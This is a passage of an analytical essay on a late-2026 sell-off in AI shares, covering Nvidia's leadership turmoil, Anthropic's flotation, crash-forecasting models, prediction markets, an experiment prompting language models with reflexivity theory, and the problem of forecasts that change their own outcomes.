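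On 12 November Nvidia announced that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned. Its shares fell by as much as 14% when trading opened but closed only 4.3% lower, and AMD and Broadcom each rose by more than 5%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Nvidia CEO exit rattles AI trade* (2026). At first, then, investors treated the resignation as a problem for Nvidia that might benefit its rivals.

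Nvidia lost 14% on Friday 20 November 2026, after reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, was examining its accounting. This time AMD, Micron and Broadcom also fell by over 10%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026). The Nasdaq dropped 5.3% that day. Agence France-Presse, in Daily Sabah, calculated that seven large technology companies had lost over $4 trillion in market value in six weeks.

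The following Monday, 23 November, Nvidia's board gave Huang his job back, and the Nasdaq-100 rose by more than 6%. But on Wednesday the Nasdaq Composite fell by as much as 4.5% before recovering to close 0.6% down, the largest rebound within a single day since April 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Wall Street Can’t Seem to Find Its Footing in the Chaos*. By 3 December it was about 10% below its October record, and it fell again the next day.

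| Close | The day's main AI news | Nasdaq Composite | Change from 6 October | Ten-year US government bond yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October | Strong demand for chips | 27,600 | – | about 5.3% |
| 12 November | Huang resigns | 25,366 | −8% | 5.1% |
| 20 November | Reports of an SEC inquiry into Nvidia | 22,618 | −18% | about 4.9% |
| 4 December | Reports that OpenAI is missing its sales target | 24,187 | −12% | 5.0% |

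By 4 December the index had recovered a little under a third of the points it lost between 6 October and 20 November. The economist Jared Bernstein and his co-author warned in late November against reading much into early recoveries. The market rallied several times during the dot-com crash and was almost back at its peak 125 trading days after its first fall, but then it fell for more than two years. After the 1987 crash, shares looked far worse at the same stage than they did in November 2026, but they then recovered fairly quickly.

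### Interest rates, the elections and Nvidia

Many investors blamed the fall on higher interest rates, which make future profits less valuable today and borrowing more expensive. In a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times, Derek Halpenny of the Japanese bank MUFG called Huang's return "a sideshow to the real issue", which he saw as higher rates undermining confidence in how companies financed AI.

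The table does not support a simple version of this explanation. The yield on ten-year government bonds was 5.31% on 5 October, according to RTTNews' *Tech-Heavy Nasdaq Jumps To New Record Closing High* (2026), and at one point on 20 November it was 4.91%. Shares therefore reached their record when long-term rates were high and fell while those rates were falling. In a common textbook formula, a share is worth

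P = D / (r − g)

where D is next year's payout to shareholders, r is the return that investors require and g is the rate at which they expect the payout to grow. Suppose that r − g was 4 percentage points for technology shares at the peak (an illustrative figure). A fall of 0.4 points in r would have raised prices by about 11%. To get an 18% fall instead, r − g has to rise to about 4.9 points. Investors would have had to demand about 1.3 points more for the risk of holding these shares, or expect growth to be 1.3 points slower, or some mixture of the two.

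Interest rates may still explain part of the sell-off. Government bond yields fell partly because the sell-off led frightened investors to buy the bonds. AI companies also pay a premium over the government's rate when they borrow, and that premium was rising. Hindustan Times reports that the premiums for Oracle and SpaceX kept climbing after Huang's return, and that bonds issued in April by CoreWeave, a heavily indebted company that rents out computing capacity, traded at about 72 cents on the dollar. Traders also came to expect the Federal Reserve to raise its rate. In early October they saw a 24% chance of an increase that month, and by mid-November they saw about a 91% chance of one in December.

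In the midterm elections on 3 November, Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, and many local ballots carried measures to restrict data centres. Steve Sosnick, an analyst at the brokerage Interactive Brokers, told Agence France-Presse that the results "really turned the tide" by showing that American voters dislike AI. UDN's *黃仁勳復職也沒用？* reports that Kristina Hooper, chief market strategist at the fund manager Man Group, ranked the elections and interest rates above Huang's departure as causes.

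Investors can anticipate an election, so the October fall doesn't rule out the elections as a cause of the downturn. But on 11 November the Nasdaq Composite was about 8% below its peak, and at the end of October the Nasdaq-100 had been 9 or 10% below its peak. The two indexes contain many of the same companies, so technology shares probably fell little, if at all, in the first week after the vote. If the elections caused the downturn, they did so slowly, perhaps by making people more worried about the next bad report.

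The case against blaming Nvidia's leadership is stronger. About 43% of the Nasdaq's point decline came before the market opened on the day Huang resigned. His return should have reversed any effect of his departure, but it moved shares for only about two days, and bond investors barely reacted. However, some investors may have heard of his troubles before he resigned, which would make Nvidia responsible for part of the earlier fall.

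Nvidia's trouble could still have mattered through its effect on finance rather than on confidence. Nvidia has invested so much in its customers that people call it the "central bank of AI". If investigators or a new chief executive made it more cautious, some companies that rent out computing capacity would have less money to build with. The SEC inquiry is more serious than the resignation because it raises doubts about the sales figures that other companies' plans rely on.

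In November the shares of the memory-chip maker Sandisk almost halved, Nvidia and Micron fell by more than a quarter, and Nebius, which rents out computing capacity, fell by 45%. Amazon and Meta were roughly unchanged and Alphabet lost 2.4%, according to UDN. Investors had turned against the companies that supply and build data centres much more than against the large companies that own them. Costlier borrowing, local opposition to construction and doubts about Nvidia fit that pattern about equally well.

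### Sales by people who had to sell

The size of the fall can be explained without a reflexive mechanism, since a change of about one percentage point in r − g is enough to produce it, but its shape is harder to explain without one.

UDN cites analysts who thought that the sharp swings in November came mainly from hedge funds that had bought popular AI shares with borrowed money and had to sell as prices dropped. These were shares in memory-chip makers, computing-rental firms and other chip companies, which had risen most earlier in the year. The surge of 23 November came from traders who had bet against Nvidia by selling borrowed shares. When the price rose, they had to buy shares back quickly to limit their losses, which pushed it higher still.

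The events of 25 November are the best evidence of such trading. President Trump announced new tariffs that day, which could explain why shares dropped, but nothing of similar importance seems to explain why the Nasdaq then regained almost four percentage points in a few hours.

If forced sales alone had caused the fall in AI shares, indebted funds should also have sold assets unrelated to AI to raise cash. There is some sign of this on 20 November, when ten of the S&P 500's eleven sectors fell, but over the whole period money moved out of AI and into other assets. According to the Reuters report *AI tech rout prompts US investors to rush into value stocks* (The Standard, 2026), the median share in the S&P 500 was still up 5% for the year on 20 November, while the index was up only 1%. Government bonds also rose.

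Investors without debts were also selling. UDN reported that, according to figures from the bank State Street, institutional investors had halved their extra holdings of technology shares over six weeks. Small investors, who in recent years had bought whenever prices dropped, bought Anthropic and Nvidia in November but sold other shares faster than at any time since the pandemic. The institutions' steady selling from mid-October looks like a change of mind rather than a response to lenders' demands. It seems most likely that a gradual loss of confidence started the fall and that borrowing made it uneven.

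Investors may also have been reacting to one another when they changed how they treated Nvidia's rivals. AMD's shares rose on bad news about Nvidia on 12 November but fell on such news eight days later. The SEC report could justify the fall if investors thought the whole industry kept its accounts in a similar way. But some may have seen others selling every chip company and concluded that the sellers knew something. Daily prices can't distinguish between these explanations.

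### Prices fell faster than earnings forecasts

A share's forward price-earnings ratio is its price divided by the profit per share that analysts expect for the coming year. For technology companies worldwide, the ratio fell below 13 in late November, its lowest since 2012 and about half its January level, according to UDN. It fell because prices dropped faster than profit forecasts, so the autumn's losses came much more from investors paying less for each dollar of expected profit than from lower forecasts. Jim Awad of Clearstead Advisors likewise told Reuters that fundamentals had not deteriorated as much as prices.

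But lower prices can't explain why the ratio halved since January, because the Nasdaq-100 was still up about 7% for the year at the end of November. Expected profits must have roughly doubled, though this is only approximate because the ratio covers technology shares around the world and the Nasdaq-100 does not. Analysts had raised their forecasts throughout the year, but by November share prices were no longer rising with them.

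Share prices can fall before profit forecasts do, because analysts often change their forecasts only after a company reports its results. Investors who doubted Nvidia's accounts would also have had reason to discount any forecast based on them. A low ratio of price to forecast earnings therefore doesn't prove that investors panicked while the facts stayed the same. The sellers may have been wrong, or they may have expected analysts to cut their forecasts soon. The profit reports of early 2027 will show which explanation is closer to the truth.

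Measured AI capability had not fallen either, but that is weaker evidence of panic than it sounds. Released models keep their test scores, so the best published score can only stay level or rise. Share prices depend on how fast investors expect models to improve and how much they expect customers to pay for the improvement, and both expectations can fall while scores on every benchmark reach new highs.

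### The Anthropic flotation

Anthropic went public on 19 November, in the middle of the sell-off. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, above its initial range of $70 to $78, and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Seven technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, bought another $26 billion of shares privately. Several of them also sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity.

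The shares opened at $111.50, which valued the company at about $2 trillion. They soon slipped to around $99, as The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports, and closed at about $89 the next day. They fell below $83 on 24 November and to just under $75 on 25 November. The price had fallen by a third within five trading days, although Anthropic published nothing in that time that would reduce the value of its business by nearly as much.

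Anthropic's price is a weaker measure of investors' general opinion of AI than the attention it received would suggest. The company sold only around 5% of its roughly 18 billion shares, so a fairly small group of buyers set its $2 trillion value. Some of them weren't expressing an opinion of AI, because funds that track an index must buy whatever it includes. The research firm Intropic estimated that these funds would account for up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). An analyst at the research firm IPOX thought that some other buyers didn't want to miss a rare chance to own part of a leading AI company.

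An investor who expects index funds to buy Anthropic shares in December has a reason to buy in November, whatever she thinks of the company. She has even more reason if she expects other investors to do the same. This is Keynes's beauty contest, with the date of the funds' purchases known in advance, and it could have raised the opening price without anybody becoming more confident about AI. The later fall would then be the result of those buyers losing their nerve.

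The flotation is still some evidence that belief in AI had survived. Large investors paid more than the proposed price range for a company with nearly $900 billion of computing commitments, six weeks into a sell-off over such commitments. They backed a developer whose models they could see customers using, the same week they sold shares in the companies that made its chips.

### The fall of 4 December

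On Friday 4 December the Nasdaq fell 2.4%, which helped to erase the American market's gain for the week, according to the Associated Press's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). The news site Semafor had reported that Nvidia would probably miss that day's deadline for filing its quarterly report, and the Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI was behind its own sales targets.

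Interest rates can't explain this fall, because expected rates dropped that day, which normally helps technology shares. Figures released that morning showed that the United States had unexpectedly lost 6,000 jobs in November. Traders then expected two further rate increases in 2027 instead of three, and bond yields fell. More shares rose than fell that day, but an index of chip companies dropped 6.4%, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). The chip index was still 32% higher than at the start of the year.

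Oracle, which is building data centres for OpenAI, fell 9.5% to its lowest price in over three years. CoreWeave, Nebius and a third data-centre company, Iren, each fell by more than 11%. Anthropic rose 4.1%. This suggests that investors were reacting to specific news about who would pay for computing capacity, since a general sell-off of AI shares would have lowered Anthropic's too. Anthropic might have risen because a rival looked weaker, or only because it was about to join the Nasdaq-100.

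Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue (its recent monthly revenue multiplied by twelve) was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and almost 20% below the company's internal target. That implies a target of about $62 billion. In late September, Axios had cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion. The two reports may have used different definitions, but if they measured the same thing, one was badly wrong and investors had been misinformed for two months about the industry's largest customer.

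RTTNews' *Renewed AI Concerns Contribute To Significant Weakness On Wall Street* (2026) attributes much of the shortfall to the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2. This is the only news from that autumn that bears on the technology itself. Customers may have found the model hardly better than the last one, which would be a reason to expect slower progress. They may also have found that it was better at things they didn't need, or preferred a competitor's model, and neither of these would be a reason to expect slower progress.

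At the end of March OpenAI had reported revenue of $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year, about double the level of eight months earlier. Investors sold despite this growth because revenue was below OpenAI's internal forecast, which few of them had known about until that day.

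## Whether swings in confidence can be forecast

People who warn of a crash in AI may be claiming that the boom is fragile, that it has a certain chance of ending within a year, or that it will end on a particular date. In the earlier example of shared belief, confidence of 75% was fragile because it would collapse if a scare pushed it below about 65%. But nobody could have worked out from this how likely such a scare was or when it would come. Evidence that a boom is fragile is therefore not enough to estimate its chance of ending within a year, and even a good estimate of that chance is not enough to predict the date.

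### Signs of fragility

Systems near a tipping point often recover more slowly from small shocks. This is called critical slowing down, and ecologists look for it in lakes and fisheries. Confidence behaved this way in the example of shared belief. In share prices, slowing would make each day's deviation from the trend more like the previous day's.

In 2016 Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues found no slowing in three American and two European share indexes before the major crashes of the past century, but they did find that prices became more variable. Cees Diks, Cars Hommes and Juanxi Wang later found slowing before the 1987 crash, but only mixed evidence of it before more recent ones.

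Trading may hide the slow recoveries that would warn of a swing in confidence. If shares reliably took weeks to recover from a dip, people could profit by buying after each dip, and their purchases would speed up the recovery. Confidence could then be near a tipping point while prices looked normal. Surveys of belief would avoid this problem, but the main surveys of AI researchers are run about once a year, too rarely to measure how quickly confidence returns to normal after a disturbance.

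In May 2026, Wang and Chen judged the fragility of each part of the AI industry separately. They proposed five checks: how far a company depends on AI, whether expected profits justify its price, whether the price is growing explosively, whether publicity is ahead of results, and whether new data centres can pay for themselves. They based their verdict on published evidence and ran none of the statistical tests.

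The test for explosive growth asks whether a price rises faster the higher it already is. Buyers who respond to the rise itself produce this pattern, but so does a young company whose profits are growing explosively. The check on data centres requires yearly AI revenue of at least

capital spending ÷ useful life + running costs + required return × money invested

Suppose a company spends $100 billion on data centres that last five years, pays $10 billion a year to run them, and needs an annual return of 10%. It must earn $40 billion a year to cover $20 billion of depreciation, $10 billion of running costs and a $10 billion return. If the chips become obsolete after three years, it must earn about $53 billion a year. Whether the same investment looks sound or reckless can therefore depend on a forecast of how fast chips will improve.

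The table compares Wang and Chen's conclusions with the falls reported six months later in CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026) and Fakti's *The AI bubble has partially burst, but the major risk remains* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal analysis.

| Part of the industry | Verdict in May 2026 | By late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading chipmakers | Well supported by revenue, though shortages might be inflating profits | Chip index down 43% from its June peak, Nvidia down 48% |
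| Speculative data-centre projects | Signs of a bubble | CoreWeave back near its flotation price after more than quadrupling |
| Private model developers | Signs of a bubble | Anthropic floated at $83 a share and traded as low as $73.85 |

Wang and Chen were right about data centres. Chipmakers, which they considered safer, fell much further than Anthropic, although Anthropic had been listed for less than a week. Some of the chipmakers' fall reversed gains that were probably too recent for Wang and Chen to have judged, since Micron's shares had nearly quadrupled in three months before losing more than half their value. A lower price doesn't prove that the earlier one was a bubble. In November, James Mackintosh of the Wall Street Journal reached almost the same verdict as Wang and Chen had in May. He thought that a "mini-bubble" around data centres and their suppliers had burst, but that nobody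 could yet tell whether a larger AI bubble was deflating.

### How often steep rises end in crashes

The best-known evidence on the chance of a crash comes from *Bubbles for Fama* (2019) by Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You, named for Eugene Fama, an economist who doubts that anyone can identify bubbles in advance. The paper covers 40 cases since the 1920s in which an American industry's shares at least doubled in two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of them, the shares fell by 40% or more within the next two years. Such crashes followed about 20% of rises of 50% and about 80% of rises of 150%.

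Wang and Chen also point out that average returns after these steep rises were not unusually low. If half of such industries lose 40% and the other half gain 60%, the average return is still 10%. Someone who sells after every steep rise avoids the crashes but also misses the gains. A steep rise is therefore more useful for judging risk than for deciding whether to sell.

With 40 cases, the margin of error on the 53% crash rate is about 15 percentage points either way. The real uncertainty is larger because several industries boomed together in the 1990s, so those cases aren't independent.

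Fakti reports that chip shares had doubled before their June 2026 peak. If they also beat the market by enough for this record to apply, the odds of a crash within two years would have been roughly even. The shares fell more than 40% in about five months. The forecast was respectable, but a single crash can't show whether 50% was a better estimate than 20% or 90%.

### The log-periodic power law model

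Didier Sornette, a physicist at ETH Zurich, and his colleagues have tried to estimate dates. Their model, the log-periodic power law, assumes that a bubble grows because traders copy one another. Each trader is either optimistic or pessimistic, and at each step takes the sign of

K × (sum of neighbours' opinions) + σ × (a random number)

Here K is the strength of imitation and σ is the strength of each trader's own whims. When K is small relative to σ, opinions are mixed. As K nears a critical value, small groups that agree merge until almost everyone holds the same opinion, and a small disturbance can then reverse the direction of the whole market.

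The model assumes that K rises steadily during a bubble and that the chance of a crash rises with it. Investors who know this will hold shares only if the price rises fast enough to compensate them. For example, if a crash would cost 20% and has a 1% chance of happening tomorrow, the price must be expected to rise by 0.2% tomorrow if there is no crash. As the danger grows, the price has to rise faster. The resulting formula is

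log p(t) = A + B(t_c − t)^β × [1 + C cos(ω log(t_c − t) + φ)]

where p(t) is the price at time t, and:

- t_c is the critical time, when a crash is most likely and after which the bubble can't continue.
- A is the logarithm of the price that the bubble would reach at t_c.
- B is negative and sets the size of the rise.
- β, between 0 and 1, sets how sharply the rise accelerates.
- C sets the size of the swings around the rise.
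- ω sets how quickly those swings get shorter.
- φ shifts the swings earlier or later.

If β is 1/3, the growth rate, ignoring the swings, increases by about 59% whenever the time left before t_c halves. The swings follow from a further assumption, that traders form small groups within larger groups. If ω is 6.36, a typical value, each swing lasts about 37% as long as the one before. Peaks might come 270, 100, 37 and 14 days before t_c, so a forecaster who has seen a few of them can extrapolate to t_c.

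Even in theory, a crash is not certain in this model, because the chance of one rises for so short a time as t_c approaches that the bubble may still end without a crash.

**Shanghai, 2009.** Bastiaensen, Cauwels and colleagues (2009) published a dated forecast, *The Chinese Equity Bubble*, on 10 July, when the Shanghai Composite index was up 65% for the year. They fitted the formula ten times to prices up to 9 July, moving the start of the data 15 days later each time. All ten critical dates fell between 10 July and 10 August, and the middle 60% fell between 17 and 27 July. The index peaked on 4 August and lost more than a fifth of its value by the end of the month.

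The forecast's narrower range was therefore about a week early, and its wider range was right. This is impressive, though the agreement among the ten fits adds little because they used mostly the same data. Bastiaensen and colleagues also allowed that the rise might end in a gentle decline instead of a crash, so only a continued rise would have clearly proved the forecast wrong.

*Are Bitcoin Bubbles Predictable?* (Wheatley, Sornette and colleagues, 2018) tested the model on four bitcoin bubbles. It estimated when each bubble would end using prices from the first 95% of its length, and again using the first 97.5%. For a 98-day bubble in 2013, the estimate was day 97 using the first 93 days of prices, and day 105 using about two more days.

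These estimates are close, but the researchers already knew when each bubble had ended. A forecaster in the middle of a bubble doesn't know that she is 95% of the way through it. Even with this advantage, only three of their eight 95% confidence intervals contained the actual peak. Four began after the peak, which the theory allows, since a bubble can burst before t_c. The last ended before the peak, which the theory doesn't allow.

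Wheatley and colleagues predicted bitcoin's value better than its timing. In March 2018, when all bitcoin was worth $170 billion, they used the number of active users to estimate that it would be worth between $39 billion and $77 billion at the end of the year. It ended the year at about $65 billion. They also expected months of volatile "sideways" prices, which was too optimistic. They consider the exact time and trigger of a crash unpredictable.

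*Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model* (2013) examined 11 crashes of Hong Kong's Hang Seng index between 1970 and 2008. In only seven did the model's parameters β and ω fall within the ranges that Sornette's group had given as signs of a coming crash. The paper also found that the predicted dates were sensitive to small changes in fit. For data ending on the day of the March 2000 peak, the best-fitting curve put the critical time 290 days away, while another curve with an error only 5% larger put it nine days away.

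Forecasters must also choose when the bubble began. For four of eight Hang Seng bubbles, earlier studies by Sornette and Anders Johansen moved the starting point from the date of the lowest price to between two months and just over three years later. This may be sensible with hindsight, but someone forecasting in real time cannot use later prices to guide the choice.

The theory also fits the data poorly. It assumes that investors need compensation for the risk of a crash, so they must always expect the price to rise, yet in 18 of 30 published fits the curve fell at some point. Graf von Bothmer and Meister fitted the curve to the Dow Jones index from 1912 to 2000 and required it to meet this condition. It then gave a warning in only 65 of the 229 periods that were followed by a crash within a year.

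In the model's favour, the 2013 paper found that a fit to data up to October 2007 could have predicted the Hang Seng's fall. By 1999, however, forecasters had used such methods to publish two crash dates in advance, and only one was right. People are also more likely to remember successful dates, so judging the method fairly would require a complete list of its forecasts.

### Forecasts of an AI crash before October 2026

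Polymarket, a betting site, ran a market on whether the AI bubble would burst by the end of 2026. It paid out only if three of a list of conditions occurred within 90 days. According to *ai bubble burst by*, a copy of the market's page, these included a 50% fall in Nvidia's shares from their record, and a 50% fall in the shares of TSMC, ASML, Broadcom, Arista or Super Micro. The price implied a 24% chance in May. Orrery's *The market moved* put it at 22% in late July, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) put it at 6% by 10 October, four days after the Nasdaq's record.

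The passage of time can explain most of this apparently large gain in confidence. A 24% chance spread evenly from mid-May to the end of December leaves about a 9% chance for the period after 10 October, so traders who had learned nothing new since May should have lowered their price to about that level.

Within six weeks the Nasdaq had fallen 18%. On 20 November Nvidia was 48% below its peak, two percentage points short of one of the bet's conditions, and it reached a new low on 25 November. Broadcom was then 41% below its high. Micron had lost 53% of its peak value and CoreWeave about three quarters, but neither was on the list of suppliers. The bet's conditions were probably still unmet when a market analyst said in The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026) that the bubble had already deflated.

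On the squared-error measure described earlier, where lower is better, the 6% forecast will score 0.004 and the 24% forecast 0.058 if the market ends in a "no", or 0.884 and 0.578 if it ends in a "yes". The traders could therefore get an excellent score even though AI shares fell steeply. That score would be fair, because they were betting on three narrow conditions, but anyone who read the 6% as the chance of a bad autumn for AI shares would have been badly misled.

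Remmelt and Marcus, in *our bet on whether the ai market will crash*, defined a crash by revenue instead of share prices. (Marcus is not the critic Gary Marcus.) Remmelt pays $5,000 if there is no crash by the end of 2026 and receives $25,000 if there is one, so he breaks even if the chance is 16.7%. At least two of these must happen:

- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
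- Nvidia earns less than $8.5 billion from data centres in any quarter up to the end of 2026.

Remmelt has almost certainly lost his bet, because by spring 2026 OpenAI and Nvidia were earning many times these amounts. Polymarket's bet was also about an "AI crash", but Remmelt would have lost his even if AI shares had halved.

Some warnings can't be scored. In July 2026, Planet Earth and Beyond's *This Should Pop The AI Bubble* argued that xAI's decision to rent most of its computing capacity to competitors was a sign of oversupply. It gave no date or probability, and its author said he couldn't predict when the bubble would burst. The Nasdaq rose to a record in October and then fell. A reader can count the warning as correct or as three months early, and it would have looked just as good if the fall had come in 2028.

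### Why a believed date should move

There is a more general argument that nobody can publish the date of a crash and be right:

1. A forecaster announces that AI shares will crash on 1 March.
2. Enough investors hear the forecast and believe it.
3. Each of them would rather sell before the crash than after it.
4. They are able to sell.
5. So prices fall before 1 March. Anyone who foresees this sells earlier still, until the fall comes on the day of the announcement.

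Publishing a future date for a crash helps to cause the crash, but makes it come before that date. The response function's only fixed point is therefore "now".

The second premise requires that believers own enough shares to move the price. If they own 2% of the shares, other investors can buy those shares at a slight discount and the forecast date can still be right, but if they own 30%, it probably can't. The Shanghai forecast may have come close partly because few Chinese investors acted on it. A method for dating crashes can therefore build a good record while most people ignore it, then stop working once that record makes it well known.

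The effect of a forecast also depends on how strongly investors believe it. Suppose a share costs $100 and investors come to believe that it has a 30% chance of falling to $70 on Friday and will otherwise stay at $100. They will now pay about 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 100, or $91. On Friday the price either drops by 23% to $70 or rises by 10% to $100. Part of the fall has come early, but any crash still happens on Friday. If investors had been certain of the fall, the price would have dropped to $70 at once and not moved on Friday. So the argument rules out forecasts of a crash date that investors are sure of, but only weakens forecasts they are unsure of. Sornette's model avoids the problem in the same way, because investors in the model know that a crash may come and accept the risk in return for a faster rise.

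**Whether investors would sell first.** An investor who expects a crash in March may prefer to hold until February, because the price may keep climbing. In 2003 Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier showed that such delays can sustain a bubble that professional traders have already recognised, since none of them knows when the others will sell. Fund managers also risk losing clients if they leave a rising market early. A forecast with a precise date is much more likely to start the selling than a vague one, such as "this year", because it gives all investors the same date to sell by. With a vague forecast, everyone can still hope to get out in time.

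Anyone who owns listed shares can sell them in seconds, but many sceptics own none. To profit from a fall, they have to borrow shares and sell them. If a sceptic does this with $1 million of shares and the price rises by 50% before the crash, she has lost $500,000, and the lender may force her to buy the shares back before the price falls. Economists cited by Wang and Chen argue that optimists can therefore set prices while pessimists stay out of the market. A precise date makes betting against shares easier, because the sceptic needs to borrow them for only a few days. Shares in private companies are harder to sell and to bet against, so a dated forecast of trouble at a private AI developer might stay valid for longer.

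The argument is therefore strongest against a confident, precise date for a swing in the price of shares that people can trade easily. It doesn't count against an estimate that AI shares have a 30% chance of halving within a year, since investors can believe that and still hold the shares if they expect a high enough return. Forecasters can also name days on which a large move is likely, such as the day Nvidia reports its results, as long as nobody knows whether the news will be good or bad.

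### Prediction-market prices as signals

Unlike an economist's annual forecast, a prediction market's price is public all day, and everyone who sees it knows that others can see it. In *Price as Focal Point*, Nechepurenko (2026) argues that such a price can help people coordinate, as when donors abandon a candidate because they expect other donors to. The effect should be strongest when the price is widely known, trusted and lasting, and when no other signal competes with it. Professionals such as donors and journalists should respond much more than voters.

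To predict which price moves matter, Nechepurenko multiplies three quantities:

persistence × (1 − two-sidedness) × (1 − concentration)

Persistence compares price changes over half an hour with changes over five minutes, and exceeds 1 when moves tend to continue in the same direction. Two-sidedness is high when buying and selling are balanced, which suggests that traders disagree. Concentration is high when a few traders hold most of the bets.

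Two shocks in the 2024 American presidential election show the difference. After the June debate between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, Trump's price on Polymarket jumped 11 percentage points, but four hours later it was only two points above its starting level. After the attempt to assassinate Trump in July, his price again jumped 11 points and stayed there. The debate scores about 0.15 and the shooting about 0.68, so Nechepurenko expects that only the shooting produced a strong enough signal to influence donors.

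These scores are rough. Nechepurenko assumed a moderate concentration for every event, gave no value for the threshold at which a signal matters, and did not test whether donors responded. The formula also gives one-sided trading a higher score, as a sign of agreement, although in a small market it can equally be a sign of manipulation. Nechepurenko acknowledges that the size of any effect on behaviour is unknown.

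Visibility is also a poor guide to accuracy. Among the markets that researchers studied in 2024, prices pointed to the right outcome in 67% of those on Polymarket, 78% on its rival Kalshi, and 93% on PredictIt, a much smaller site that limited each trader's bets to $850. The sites differed in other ways too, so the limit may not explain PredictIt's higher accuracy.

The AI bubble market had the visibility problem on a small scale. Orrery listed its trading volume in July at only $2,500, and its price had moved by 5.4 points in a day. 24/7 Wall St. nevertheless presented the market's 6% probability in October as "real money" pricing a 94% chance that "the AI trade holds", and told people waiting for a sell-off that they were betting against the crowd. But AI shares could have a bad year without meeting the market's three narrow conditions. An investor who believed 24/7 Wall St. and bought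 AI shares would have lost money in November.

Probably few people did. The Polymarket post behind the article had five likes, and Astral Codex Ten observed in January that most news sources still didn't cite prediction markets, even on questions their readers would care about. A price may matter more when it concerns a single company's decision. Also on 10 October, traders gave a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause training that month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). Anthropic's managers could learn little from that number, but a chip supplier who trusted it had a reason to delay expansion.

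### Telling language models about reflexivity

If confidence moves in reflexive cycles, forecasters who understand the cycles might do better. *Reflexivity as Prompt* (Park, 2026) tested this on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. The theory came from the investor George Soros, who argues that rising prices improve companies' real prospects, for example by making it cheaper to raise money, so the higher prices seem justified until the process reverses.

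The models forecast whether the S&P 500 would rise or fall in each of the 144 months of 1996–2001 and 2004–2009, using data from either the previous 36 months or the previous 60. Park removed the dates and rescaled the prices to make the episodes harder to recognise. Every version of the test gave the models a description of the stages of a boom and bust. Some versions added company earnings, then Soros's explanation, then an account of how it works at each stage.

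| Model | Months of history | Correct with prices only | Correct with the full theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36 | 54.9% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | 60 | 52.8% | 59.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36 | 56.2% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 56.2% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36 | 54.9% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 54.9% | 59.0% |

Park reads the uneven results as evidence that each model has its own assumptions about markets. The results could also be mostly chance. Random guesses over 144 months would often score anywhere between 42% and 58%, and even the best result is barely outside that range. American shares rise in more months than they fall, so always guessing "up" would usually beat 50%.

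During the dot-com boom, Soros's theory led Claude to correctly identify shares as overpriced, but Claude's forecasts then turned pessimistic too early. Park measured the results with the Sharpe ratio, which compares an investor's gains with how much they vary. With 36 months of history, Claude's ratio for the dot-com years fell from 0.45 to 0.13 when Park added the theory to the data on prices and earnings. Simply holding the shares would have produced a ratio of 0.65, higher than any version of any model. The theory helped more consistently during the financial crisis, when falling asset prices directly weakened the banks.

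The experiment tests whether knowing about reflexivity improves a forecast, not whether the forecast stays accurate after publication. Nobody traded on the models' answers, so the forecasts couldn't move the market. If millions of investors asked the same three models when to sell AI shares, it would be much harder for the models to answer correctly.

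## How to make and publish forecasts that change their subject

A forecaster who expects her forecast to affect AI progress can attach conditions to it, delay it, forecast something nearer, or say what reaction she has assumed. Each option has a drawback, usually that it makes the forecast less useful to readers or harder to check afterwards. The usual ways of scoring forecasters can also reward her for changing the outcome.

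### Conditional forecasts

Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI has a 60% chance of automating coding by a set date if parliament passes no new rule on training AI models, and a 25% chance if it does. She also thinks the rule has about a 43% chance of passing, so her overall forecast is 45%. The two conditional forecasts are more useful than the overall one. A company that is sure the rule will fail should plan on 60%, and a legislator deciding how to vote needs to compare 60% with 25%. Publishing the 45% forecast can also make it wrong. If it alarms enough legislators to raise the rule's chance of passing to 80%, the overall chance of automated coding falls to 32%, while the conditional forecasts remain correct.

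The pair of forecasts stays correct only if publishing it affects the outcome through the rule alone. If the 60% forecast also attracts investors, the chance without a rule might rise to 65%, and the forecaster would have to account for that separately.

Nobody can score the forecast for the branch that parliament doesn't take. If the rule passes, the 25% can be checked when the date arrives, but the 60% never can. A forecaster who favours the rule could therefore publish 95% instead of 60%. If legislators believe her and pass the rule, nobody can prove that she exaggerated. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) credits Othman and Sandholm (2010) with pointing out that experts may have an incentive to mispredict when somebody chooses an action based on their forecasts. A later proposal is for the decision maker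 to choose partly at random, so that either forecast may be tested. No parliament would pass AI laws at random, but a company could randomly choose which of its teams get a new coding model and score the forecasts for both groups.

A correct conditional forecast can also mislead people about what an action would do. In this invented example, fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and parliament is more likely to act when progress is fast:

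| | If progress is fast | If progress is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that parliament passes the rule | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of automated coding without the rule | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of automated coding with the rule | 60% | 10% |

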